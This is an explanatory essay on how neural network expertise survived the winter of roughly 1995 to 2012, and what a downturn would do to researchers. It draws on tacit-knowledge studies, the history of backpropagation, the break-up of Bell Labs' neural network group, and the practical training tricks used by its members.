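# How neural network expertise survived until 2012, and what a downturn would do to today's AI researchers

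## What neural network researchers know, and how a downturn can destroy it

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, and nearly every AI system now in wide use is built on them. They produced some impressive results in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but then progress stalled. During the neural network winter, from about 1995 to 2012, the method had low standing and little funding within machine learning, the study of programs that improve with data. The field had also contracted after 1969. A student who took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that he came away thinking neural networks had become a backwater. By then, many researchers had switched to support vector machines, which sort examples into categories by finding the widest gap between them.

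The return to neural networks took about two years. Starting in 2010, programs competed each year to sort photographs from a collection called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Nobody entered a modern, many-layered neural network in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. In 2012 one team, from the University of Toronto, entered such a network, AlexNet, and won with an error rate of 16.4%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks of this kind, as did almost all of the 36 teams in 2014. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57%, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

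*Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes AlexNet as basically the kind of network that LeCun and his collaborators had been developing for many years, with a few novelties added. The skill of building and training such networks must therefore have survived the winter. Perhaps some people kept practising it, or perhaps the published record was good enough for newcomers to learn it from publications alone. Which of these happened matters for predicting what a downturn would do to today's researchers, because a funding cut could break up the profession while leaving its publications intact.

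Researchers disagree about how deserted the field was. The same three scientists have written that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" the method until 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own laboratory was a competitor, calls this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, because networks of the same type, running on graphics chips, had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 and beaten the human score. He has a stake in the credit, but his example, if anything, adds to the evidence for continued practice, since it means that more than one group could still do this work before mainstream researchers returned to it.

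### Networks, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ). The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer receives the brightness of every pixel, and the last gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. What the network can do depends on its weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training.

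Backpropagation is the usual way of working out the adjustments. The program compares the network's output with the right answer and computes an error, E. Then it works backwards from the last layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find the gradient ∂E/∂w for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. The program then moves each weight a small step against its gradient, w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a step size that the researcher picks. After thousands or millions of examples, the error has usually fallen a long way. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised the method in 1986, though others had found the basic idea earlier. This one-line rule does not settle how large η should be, how to set the starting weights, how many layers to use or when to give up on a run.

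A convolutional network is a neural network designed for images. It slides a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, across the picture and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at each position, so 25 weights can detect a vertical edge wherever it appears. A single neuron connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 image would need 40,000 weights. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. The document reader that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters (mostly weights), by Understanding AI's count, and AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

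### What a paper can carry

A library could have preserved all this only to the extent that people can write their skills down. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, thought that a good part of any skill always consists of "things that we know but cannot tell" (*Tacit Knowing*, 1962). A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, or while believing a quite mistaken explanation. People do teach skills, but Polanyi argued that instructions leave a gap which the pupil closes by her own intelligent effort, and that what she discovers in doing so is what the teacher could not say. The lists of symptoms in medical textbooks are useless to students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

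This kind of know-how is called tacit knowledge. People use it without having fully written it down, and they pass it on mainly by working together. Codified knowledge is know-how that people have recorded in papers, manuals, code, data or trained networks, so that others can use it without ever having met them.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Later he did the same at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He wanted to know where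 each group had got its information and whether it had been enough, which he could easily check by seeing whether the group's laser worked.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody he spoke to had managed to build a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, somebody had moved for a longer period. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had not built the device, and both failed.

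The documents could leave out quite mundane details. Collins gave an example much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). On the circuit diagram, a line joins a large capacitor to the top electrode. The capacitor is heavy, so a builder with only the diagram naturally stands it on the bench. The lead to the electrode is then too long, its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) is too high, and the laser will not fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. Written instructions could also imply that the work had to be more precise than it did. One laboratory handed over equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British group that believed this found the job impossible, but another British group filed the shapes roughly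 from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

Collins's study is small, and he is careful about its limits. He chose scientists likely to suit his argument, working on a device so new that nobody could have learned to make it as a student. He allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately, because the universities saw each other as rivals. One said that he told visitors nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth". In 1974 Collins described the early articles as little more than priority claims, but in the 2021 interview he remembers the journals as having very good information, which would make the failures more striking. The articles also improved over time. A later one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American group set out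 to build a laser from it, although they began by phoning the authors.

It mattered to Polanyi whether a trick was impossible to write down or merely unwritten. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) uses a looser definition, which covers anything that scientists pass on by personal contact and have not set out in words, formulas or diagrams, for whatever reason. Someone may be keeping a trick secret, or the journal may have had no room for it. Two laboratories may be watching different variables, so that one never thinks to ask about a trick and the other never thinks to mention it. A scientist may also do something that matters without knowing that it matters, and a visitor may pick up the habit without either of them noticing. The looser definition seems the right one for studying a downturn, because an unrecorded trick is lost once its last user has retired, whether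 or not it could have been written down.

The 2001 paper also describes a much longer delay. A team in Moscow had measured how slowly a sapphire crystal stops ringing, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could match the result. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, hosted a Russian colleague in their own laboratory for another week, and still failed. They finally matched it in June 1999, during his next visit, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The Glasgow group had kept believing the Moscow result throughout because they had seen how their Russian colleague worked. People who have been close to a working method will persist through months of failure that would lead a newcomer to try something else. That confidence is useful in a winter, when most colleagues are sure the method is finished and there are many reasons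 to stop early.

It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks. Code can be copied exactly, unlike a laser, and a stranger can run it. Most ImageNet entries were also using convolutional networks a year after AlexNet won, so much of the skill must have spread quickly, by whatever route.

### Four things that can happen to a specialist

A downturn may leave a specialist at work with less money and fewer readers. It may move her to a related subject, such as support vector machines, where she still writes programs and measures errors but no longer trains networks. It may push her out of research altogether, and she then begins to forget what she knows, at a rate psychologists have measured for other skills. Or it may end the training of her successors, which can happen even if she keeps her job and is easy to miss because it has no immediate effect.

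Fisher (1967), in *The Last Invariant Theorists*, studied the mathematicians of a branch of algebra that dwindled until people spoke of its death. He found that scientists mostly expect good work to attract followers on its merits, and see the importance of creating "a generation of successors" only in rising, declining or embattled specialities. He also observes that when mathematicians disagree over whether a theory is worth pursuing, the argument is in effect settled only when one of the groups disappears. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if weapons design stopped and no new designers learned the craft from the old ones, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Making it again would then be partly reinvention rather than copying.

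A downturn can do two kinds of damage. Dispersal happens when teams break up and their members move to other employers or subjects. Skill loss happens when know-how disappears because the people who have it retire, forget it or stop practising, and nobody has learned it from them. In a hypothetical company laboratory in 1996, a director, two researchers and a programmer train networks to read postcodes. One of the researchers can tell within the first hour, from the way the error falls, whether a run is worth continuing, but she has never managed to explain how she does it.

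Suppose the company closes the laboratory. The director takes a university chair and starts two students a year on neural networks. The researcher with the eye for a good run goes to a bank, where she trains small networks to spot forged cheques. The other researcher switches to support vector machines, and the programmer leaves for a games company. Losing the team matters, because none of them can do alone what the four did together. Yet ten years later a few phone calls would bring most of the team back, and the director has taught some twenty more people, so the skill has, if anything, spread.

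Suppose the company keeps the laboratory open but stops hiring and takes no students. Over fifteen years the researcher with the good eye retires, her colleague becomes a manager, the programmer dies, and the director falls out of practice. The papers are still in the library and the code is still on its disk. In 2011 a newcomer follows the papers exactly, but her network's error does not fall. She can't tell whether the fault is in her data or her code, or whether she is stopping the training too soon, and there is nobody to ask. She may well work it out, since the papers narrow the search, but she will be rediscovering things that four people in the laboratory once knew. Anyone counting laboratories or publications would have seen no warning of this loss.

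### Why expertise does not pile up like hardware

An overhang is a stock of inputs that builds up while progress in a field is halted and can be used at once when progress resumes. Computing power is the standard example, and the winter left a large overhang of it. Nvidia built its graphics chips for video games and in 2006 opened them up to other kinds of calculation. Data accumulated as well. According to Understanding AI, the group that assembled ImageNet's 14 million labelled pictures was hardly thinking about neural networks. The Toronto team could use both the chips and the data in 2012, and neither had required neural network researchers to stay in practice.

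Expertise needs people who keep using it and younger people who learn it from them, and outsiders seldom have a reason to pay for either. The contrast with hardware is strongest for tacit expertise. Codified expertise can be stored on a disk much as a chip can be stored on a shelf, and chips themselves go out of date. Some useful skills can also develop in other fields. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute AlexNet's victory partly to Alex Krizhevsky's very efficient use of graphics chips, and a programmer could have learned to use those chips by working on weather simulations.

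Suppose a hypothetical field has 40 specialists with 30-year careers and evenly spread ages, and none of them leaves early or trains a successor. After a 17-year winter, about 17 of them would still be working. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it would grow about 360-fold over the same period. Keeping the field at 40 would have required only four new specialists every three years.

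## How the researchers scattered, 1969 to 2003

Neural network researchers had already scattered once before the winter began. In the early 1960s, three American groups were building machines that learned by adjusting weights. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, worked on the perceptron. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, worked on Madaline, and a team at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Minos. Their working machines had only one layer of adjustable weights, and all three groups knew that was not enough.

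The simplest task that a single layer cannot do is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A neuron of the time fired when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeded a threshold θ. To fire when only one input is on, it needs w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the neuron also fires, incorrectly, when both inputs are on. An extra neuron between the inputs and the output can fix this by detecting when both inputs are on and suppressing the output. Engineers could set that neuron's weights by hand, but they had no dependable rule for learning them.

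### Who left after 1969, and who had already gone

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of AI research at MIT, proved theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) about what single-layer machines cannot do. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the work to machines with more layers would be sterile. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that two of the three groups had left the field before *Perceptrons* came out, although the book has a reputation for having killed the field.

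Widrow's group had tried for years to train two layers but never found a rule as good as their rule for one. That rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and the input, w ← w + η(t − y)x, where t is the desired output and y the actual one. By the mid-1960s the group had stopped building neural networks and was using the rule in antennas and telephone systems, where it worked very well. SRI's money for Minos ran out in 1966, and the team moved into robotics and symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Widrow told Olazaran that he found the 1969 theorems pretty much irrelevant because his group had been studying much more complicated networks, but he didn't go back to defend neural networks.

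Rosenblatt carried on. His main sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. By then Rosenblatt was also running memory experiments on rats and looking for ways to detect planets around other stars. His last perceptron, Tobermory, filled a large room. It was named after a talking cat in a short story, and he meant it to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

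The researchers mostly dispersed, and in some cases this did the skill no harm. More engineers probably used Widrow's rule in the 1970s than when it was part of neural network research. The SRI researchers still worked at the same institute, although they no longer trained networks. If know-how disappeared anywhere, it was most likely at Cornell. Only twenty years later, Olazaran had trouble finding out much about Rosenblatt's later machines.

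Fewer new people entered the field, too. Minsky said in 1981 that he and Papert had spent a year too long on the book and had solved all the easy problems. "We didn't leave anything for students to do," he said. He also claimed that ten years then passed without another significant paper, which is hard to accept, because Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen and Christoph von der Malsburg in Europe, and Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan all worked on neural networks in the 1970s. Many of them presented their work as psychology or brain research. Olazaran thinks they worked too independently to change what the rest of AI thought, which may be true, but they kept the subject going. Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 had a design much like that of the network LeCun trained to read digits nine years later.

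The dates of the departures suggest that the groups left because they were stuck on a technical problem and had somewhere better to go, and that the book mainly discouraged others from replacing them. These dates don't depend on Olazaran's theory or his informants' memories. He was defending the view that scientific controversies end through alliances and rhetoric and never through evidence alone, and his informants were recalling events from twenty years earlier in which they had a stake.

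### Backpropagation, several times over

The rule they lacked was backpropagation. Rosenblatt had used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 for a procedure that never worked well enough. One obstacle was that the output of a neuron in the machines of the 1960s jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold. A slight change in a weight therefore nearly always left the output unchanged, so the gradient was zero and couldn't be used to tell which way to adjust the weight.

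David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the weighted sum of the inputs. Its slope is y(1 − y), which is easy to compute. An output neuron's share of the error is then δ = y(1 − y)(t − y). A neuron j in an earlier layer has no desired output of its own, so it gets its share from the neurons k that it feeds:

δⱼ = yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

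Neuron j gets a larger share of the error the more strongly it is connected to neurons that were wrong. Each weight then changes by η times the signal it carries times the δ of the neuron it leads to. This is Widrow's rule with δ in place of the plain error, and the three authors derived it as a generalisation of that rule. The work that Widrow's group did before leaving was therefore still useful twenty years later to people who could learn it by reading.

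Several others had worked out backpropagation before Rumelhart's group. Control engineers, who work out how to steer rockets or chemical plants, had very similar mathematics by the 1950s and 1960s. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a version in 1969. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, also mention a version by Linnainmaa from 1970. Paul Werbos included another in his 1974 Harvard thesis. David Parker in the United States and LeCun in France each found their own version in the first half of the 1980s, at about the same time as Rumelhart's group.

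Werbos had the most frustrating time. He told Olazaran that he went to see Minsky in 1970 or 1971 with a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky wasn't interested. Minsky brought up the visit himself while answering a question about funding, though he needed help with the name. He had thought the method impractical because it learns slowly and tends to get stuck. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training multilayer perceptrons. A Harvard scientist told him that it was clear and would work but was not enough for a doctorate. He ended up applying the method to political forecasting, at the suggestion of the political scientist Karl Deutsch. In 1981 Charles Smith at MIT turned down his request to support a project on neural networks. By Werbos's account, Smith then moved to a foundation that helped pay for Rumelhart's group. Werbos suspects that his idea reached the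 group by word of mouth, but Rumelhart flatly denied having heard of him before it published.

Much of this duplication did not result from the dispersal. The control engineers had never belonged to the field, so its break-up cannot have separated them from it. Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group made their discoveries within a few years of one another, when interest was rising, and near-simultaneous discovery is common in healthy sciences. The sociologist Robert Merton even argued that every scientific discovery is in principle made more than once.

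Werbos is a better candidate. He had a solution to the problem on which three groups had been stuck, but the paper that made the method popular came twelve years after his thesis. He told Minsky, his examiners and Smith about it, but none of them needed it. In 1962 he could have taken it to Widrow, to SRI or to Rosenblatt, and any of them would probably have tried it within the month. By 1972 Widrow was designing filters, SRI was building robots and Rosenblatt was dead. The researchers' dispersal seems to have delayed the method's adoption, and libraries could not have prevented that.

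How much time it cost is less clear. Minsky thought 1970 computers were perhaps too slow. Papert told Olazaran that the 1986 experiments were tiny and that anybody could have run them even in the 1960s, though he was also trying to make backpropagation sound trivial. He doubted that finding it sooner would have changed anything, because nobody was paying attention. Twelve years is therefore an upper limit on the delay, and part of that time may have been lost anyway.

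### Haigh's objection

Popular histories usually treat this episode as part of a "first AI winter", which supposedly lasted from 1974 to 1980. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that it never happened. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241 members, and had 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh suggests that any tightening of funding mostly affected a few famous laboratories, whose staff and graduates later wrote the memoirs.

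Society membership is a loose measure, since it costs little to join and many of the new members may have been curious rather than skilled. Haigh presents his figures as a first step. Even so, they make a general collapse in AI hard to believe. What happened to neural networks can be explained without one, since Haigh counts people across AI, which was overwhelmingly symbolic in the 1970s. In a later column, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, he reports that AI textbooks had dropped all discussion of neural networks by the time AI entered mainstream computer science teaching in the 1980s.

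Neural network expertise still shrank after 1969, but by Haigh's numbers the field around it was growing fast, which makes the contraction look stranger. The growth may even have contributed to it, since the SRI team could move straight into robotics. A method can lose its experts without anyone losing a job, so people predicting the effects of a downturn should probably worry about this as much as about budgets.

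According to Haigh, computer science departments had mostly shut out neural network researchers, but engineering schools and psychology departments had not. Rumelhart, for example, was a psychologist. When Haigh, then a student, interviewed the AI group at Manchester University in 1994, two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and they had come from electrical engineering and physics. The head of the group called neural networks the most recent of AI's few successes, apparently considering them new even though the method dated from the 1950s.

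Haigh does accept a later collapse, at the end of the 1980s, when a boom in expert systems ended. These were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In another of his columns for Communications of the ACM, he describes the two-decade slump that followed as the real AI winter. Neural networks had not caused that boom, and they were on the rise at the time.

### From revival to the wrong side of fashion

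Backpropagation made neural networks popular again almost at once. An annual "Learning Workshop" began at Snowbird, Utah, in 1986, and the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) took place in 1987. Researchers trained networks to pronounce English text and read postcodes, among many other tasks.

Then a competitor appeared. Support vector machines date from 1992. To find the widest gap between two categories, give each example a label, +1 or −1, and let x be its list of measurements. The computer looks for weights w and an offset b that make ½‖w‖² as small as possible while keeping

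labelᵢ × (w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1

for every example. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so small weights mean a wide gap. If no flat boundary separates the categories, the user can choose a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The boundary can then curve, and the problem is no harder to solve.

The main attraction of support vector machines was convexity. The quantity being minimised is shaped like a bowl, so any method that keeps going downhill ends at the same lowest point. The error of a neural network has many low points, and where a run ends depends on where it began. Two strangers who use the same support vector software with the same settings on the same data should get the same answer, but if they each train a neural network they may not, and the one with more experience is likely to do better. Support vector machines probably appealed to researchers partly because they needed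 less tacit knowledge. They also did very well on the small datasets that researchers then had.

Reviewers began to treat convexity as a requirement, which LeCun called "convexitis". A French pioneer of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that for years reviewers sent back his papers, complaining that neural networks weren't convex.

The most often repeated evidence of the field's low standing comes from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). They write that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. The correlation was positive for support vector machines, Bayesian networks (which represent how probable events depend on one another) and variational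 methods (a way of approximating difficult probabilities).

The remark comes without a number or a reference, and a correlation cannot show whether papers on neural networks faced prejudice or were simply worse. If the best young researchers had moved to support vector machines, the papers might have deserved to do worse. But the results in the same article make it hard to think that neural networks had reached their limit. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 held back for testing, the best support vector machine in the comparison had an error rate of 0.6%. Simard and colleagues' own convolutional network had 0.4%, which they believed was the best result to date. The difference of about 20 digits does little to settle the matter, but neural networks did at least as well as the method that had displaced them. Simard and colleagues thought research had slowed because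 people believed that good results needed "arcane black magic", so they published a simpler recipe.

### How many believers were there?

According to the legend of the winter, a handful of researchers kept believing in neural networks while everybody else laughed. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world could get the machines to work at the time. He also recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory as a guest professor, somebody had to eat with him and nobody wanted to.

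Figures in the same article fit the legend badly. In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, and found 106,278 publications using neural network terms and 65,522 using symbolic AI terms. They then compared the number of publications cited from each set between 1935 and 2005. Symbolic AI led from the early 1960s until neural networks clearly overtook it in the mid-1990s, around the time their winter is supposed to have begun.

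These figures need some care because the totals run up to 2018 and so include several years of boom. They also compare neural networks with symbolic AI, which was doing very badly that decade too, and neither search included support vector machines, the method that was replacing neural networks in machine learning. The search terms would also match a civil engineering paper that used a small ready-made network to predict river levels. Cardon and colleagues describe the recovery of the mid-1990s as taking place "under the banner of deep learning", which can't be right if, as they also say, Hinton coined that term in 2006.

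Still, the literature was too large for a handful of people to have produced. The journals *Neural Networks* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* appeared throughout the winter, and the Snowbird workshop met every year. The leading AI textbook of 1995 devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks, and Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM* that Manchester students were learning about them in ordinary second-year courses at around the same time.

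Even LeCun was less of an outcast than the lunch story suggests. The same researcher recalled that CVPR, the main computer vision conference, kept refusing LeCun's papers. But LeCun lists himself in *Biographical Sketch* as one of CVPR's programme chairs in 2000 and as programme chair in 2006. His colleagues evidently respected him enough to let him run their conference, even though they did not think much of his method.

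The legend and the figures can both be roughly right if they are about different skills. Plenty of people could train a small two-layer network on tidy data. Far fewer could get good results from a convolutional network, or from any network with many layers. Simard and colleagues noted in 2003 that convolutional networks had existed for many years without becoming popular with engineers, which they attributed to the difficulty of programming them. The estimate of five laboratories is one man's recollection and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. But many-layered networks were the ones that mattered in 2012, and the legend is a better guide than the publication counts to how many people could train them.

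### The break-up at Bell Labs

One of the few places with this rarer skill was the Adaptive Systems Research Department at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. Larry Jackel and Richard Howard founded it in 1984 or 1985 (accounts differ), and the break-up of AT&T shaped its character. In January 1982 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, agreed with the government to give up its local companies in return for the right to sell computers. Its assets fell from about $152 billion to $34 billion, and it lost a licence fee that had supported open-ended research. Law's *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* (2023) describes how this pushed the laboratories towards research that might lead to products.

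The group combined skills rarely found together. Some members designed chips that ran neural networks directly in hardware, and others worked on the theory of learning. One of the chips, ANNA, first tested in 1992, held 4,096 weights and could do 4 billion multiplications and additions a second. The US Postal Service supplied the group with more than 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and Law stresses how much work postal staff and contractors put into them. In 1988, an early network misread 6% of the digits, while the group put the human error rate at 2.5%. LeCun joined that year, after working in Hinton's group in Toronto, and began training convolutional networks with backpropagation.

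Support vector machines came out of the same group. LeCun's *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research* lists them among the group's achievements. Vladimir Vapnik, whose theory they rest on, was still LeCun's colleague in 2002. Bernhard Boser, one of their inventors, also worked on the ANNA chip. So at least in New Jersey, the two sides of the quarrel about convexity got along well enough to share a department, and the rise of support vector machines did not by itself break up the team.

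LeCun told the story of AT&T's convolutional network patents in a series of Twitter posts, which the blog flyingpenguin preserved in *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*. AT&T filed two patents, in 1989 and 1990. It then bought NCR, which made cheque-sorting machines for banks, and the researchers worked with a team of engineers to build a complete cheque reader. A French bank, Crédit Mutuel de Bretagne, was the first to use it, to verify amounts in its cash machines. Banks began using it commercially in 1995. The system read about half the cheques and passed the rest to human operators.

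In 1996 AT&T split into three companies. The researchers stayed with AT&T, which kept the telephone services. The engineers who had helped turn the networks into a working system went to Lucent, which made telephone equipment. The product staff went to NCR. The lawyers gave NCR the patents because it was selling the machines, but according to LeCun nobody there knew what a convolutional network was.

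He says that he became a bit depressed because he was more or less forbidden to work on his own invention, and that he stopped working on machine learning. He became head of a renamed department and, with his colleague Léon Bottou, started DjVu, a project to compress scanned documents for the web. He returned to convolutional networks only after leaving AT&T in early 2002, hoping that NCR would not notice that it owned the patents on them. NCR did not notice, and the patents expired in 2007.

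The blogger who saved the posts is hostile to LeCun. He scolds LeCun for ignoring the patents and argues that it made sense for the company selling the product to hold them. The dates fit those LeCun gives elsewhere, but it is harder to say how much the patents mattered. LeCun mentions that neural networks were becoming unpopular anyway and that the internet was taking off. A new department head in 1996 might well have chosen image compression regardless of the patents.

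"Stopped" also needs some qualification. By his own account elsewhere, much of his department's work and background was in machine learning, and he ran the Snowbird workshop every year from 1997. He also says that he and his colleagues used these years to write up their work from the early 1990s. The main result was a 47-page journal article on document recognition, published in 1998, which describes the seven-layer network in detail. If the group had been allowed to keep building, it might never have found the time to write so much down. By 2003 the MNIST digits were also free on his website, so people who had never been to Holmdel could use both the article and the data.

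LeCun estimates that the machines were still reading between 10 and 20% of all cheques in the United States in the early 2000s. The network's weights were fixed in the product, so banks could keep using it whether or not anyone at NCR could have trained a replacement. The machines' wide use could therefore make the technology look healthy even if that expertise had been lost.

### Where the group went

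Most of the department left AT&T in early 2002. A photograph taken just before shows nine people, and LeCun says where most of them were in 2006. Vapnik, Bottou, Hans-Peter Graf and Eric Cosatto were at the Princeton laboratories of NEC, a Japanese electronics company. LeCun had also worked there briefly before becoming a professor at New York University in 2003. Patrick Haffner was still at AT&T, and Joern Ostermann was at a university in Hanover. Five of the nine had therefore moved to the same employer, and the core of the team stayed largely together. Earlier members had dispersed more widely. Patrice Simard was at Microsoft, where he wrote the 2003 article with its simpler recipe, and Yoshua Bengio, a former postdoctoral researcher at Bell Labs, was running his own group in Montreal.

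The split broke the chain from research to product, and nobody seems to have rebuilt it in one place during the winter. The work on chips was no longer useful to the group in the way it had been. On his page about the department, LeCun wrote that its chips might turn out to have been the last neural network chips to do anything useful, which shows how little future that line of work seemed to have. He himself lost about six years of practice, at an age when he might have trained several students. The engineers who went to Lucent are harder to trace, and they may have taken with them a good deal of knowledge about making a network reliable enough for a bank to use.

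The knowledge of how to train the networks survived much better. In 1995 a large part of it was in a single department at AT&T, which the company could have closed quickly. By 2003 people who had learned it there were at Microsoft, NEC, AT&T, New York University and Montreal. Nobody at AT&T had intended this. If NCR's lawyers had taken an interest in its patents, or if LeCun had enjoyed image compression a little more, there would have been one fewer group working on convolutional networks in the 2000s, which would have mattered because there were so few.

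The move to universities probably did the most good, because LeCun's new job produced a new class of doctoral students each year. A corporate department can take visitors and hire people who already have the skill, but it doesn't produce doctoral students. Fu Jie Huang, one of the nine people in the 2002 photograph, was a doctoral student at New York University by 2006.

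## The practical knowledge of training networks, and how much of it was written down

The people who left Bell Labs took years of practical experience with them. How much a newcomer needed their help depended on what had been published. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explained backpropagation in about three pages of *Nature*. A competent programmer could probably have turned its equations into a working program in a few days. She would then have had to choose several numerical settings with little help from the article.

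"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" (1986) says to start with small random weights. The weights have to differ because two neurons in the same layer that start out identical receive identical corrections and stay identical. One caption gives a range of −0.3 to 0.3 for a network with six inputs, but no rule for adapting it to a bigger network. The captions also give the step size, which is 0.1 for the six-input network but starts at 0.005 for a five-layer network that learned family relationships. The paper doesn't explain why the second network needed a step 20 times smaller. It does report that networks very rarely got stuck in poor local minima, where the error is still high but any small change to the weights increases it. A reader who hadn't trained many networks had to take this on trust, and if her own network stopped improving, she could easily suspect that it was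 stuck in one.

Some of the missing reasons appeared a year later in a journal about computer speech. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained networks to memorise 20 pairs of random ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s. A network with 10 neurons between input and output needed 212 passes through the data on average. A network with 100 such neurons needed 531, even though the task should have been easier with more neurons. It was slower because each output neuron had 100 incoming weights. When all of those weights change at once, the neuron's total input changes about ten times as much as it would with 10 weights, and overshoots. Plaut and Hinton divided the step size by the number of inputs, and the average fell to 121 passes.

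They also found that extra layers slowed learning. On a similar task with 10 pairs, a network with one middle layer took 100 passes to learn, and one with four took 373. Researchers struggled to train deep networks for another twenty years.

Training settings alone could make a large difference, even on the best-known examples. In *Tempering Backpropagation Networks* (1995), Schraudolph and Sejnowski adjusted the step size for each weight according to how many connections ran into and out of its neuron. Their networks learned the family relationships task from the 1986 article more than ten times faster.

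### The tricks of the trade

Much of this knowledge spread by word of mouth. In 1996 Genevieve Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller organised a NIPS workshop called Tricks of the Trade. One presentation there, "The BackPropagation CookBook", became the chapter *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). *Efficient Backprop* offers tricks that are "rarely exposed in serious technical publications" and explains why each one works. Journal editors may have thought such tricks too trivial to print, although a single one could save a reader weeks.

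One trick is to shift every input so that its average over the training examples is zero. All of a neuron's weights share the same δ, so their corrections differ only through the inputs. If the inputs are never negative, as with pixel brightnesses, a single example can't raise some of the neuron's weights and lower others. When one weight needs to rise and another to fall, they have to zigzag towards their targets over many examples.

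The inputs should also be on a similar scale, because an input's scale affects how sharply the error curves. Near a minimum, the error along one direction is approximately E = ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. With η = 1/h, one step reaches the minimum, but with η above 2/h, each step lands further away than the last. If one input is ten times larger than another, the error curves 100 times more sharply in the direction of its weight, so h might be 100 for that weight and 1 for the other. η must then stay below 0.02 to keep the first weight from diverging, and at 0.01 the second weight closes only 1% of its remaining distance with each step. It needs about 460 steps to get 99% of the way, compared with one or two if the inputs were rescaled.

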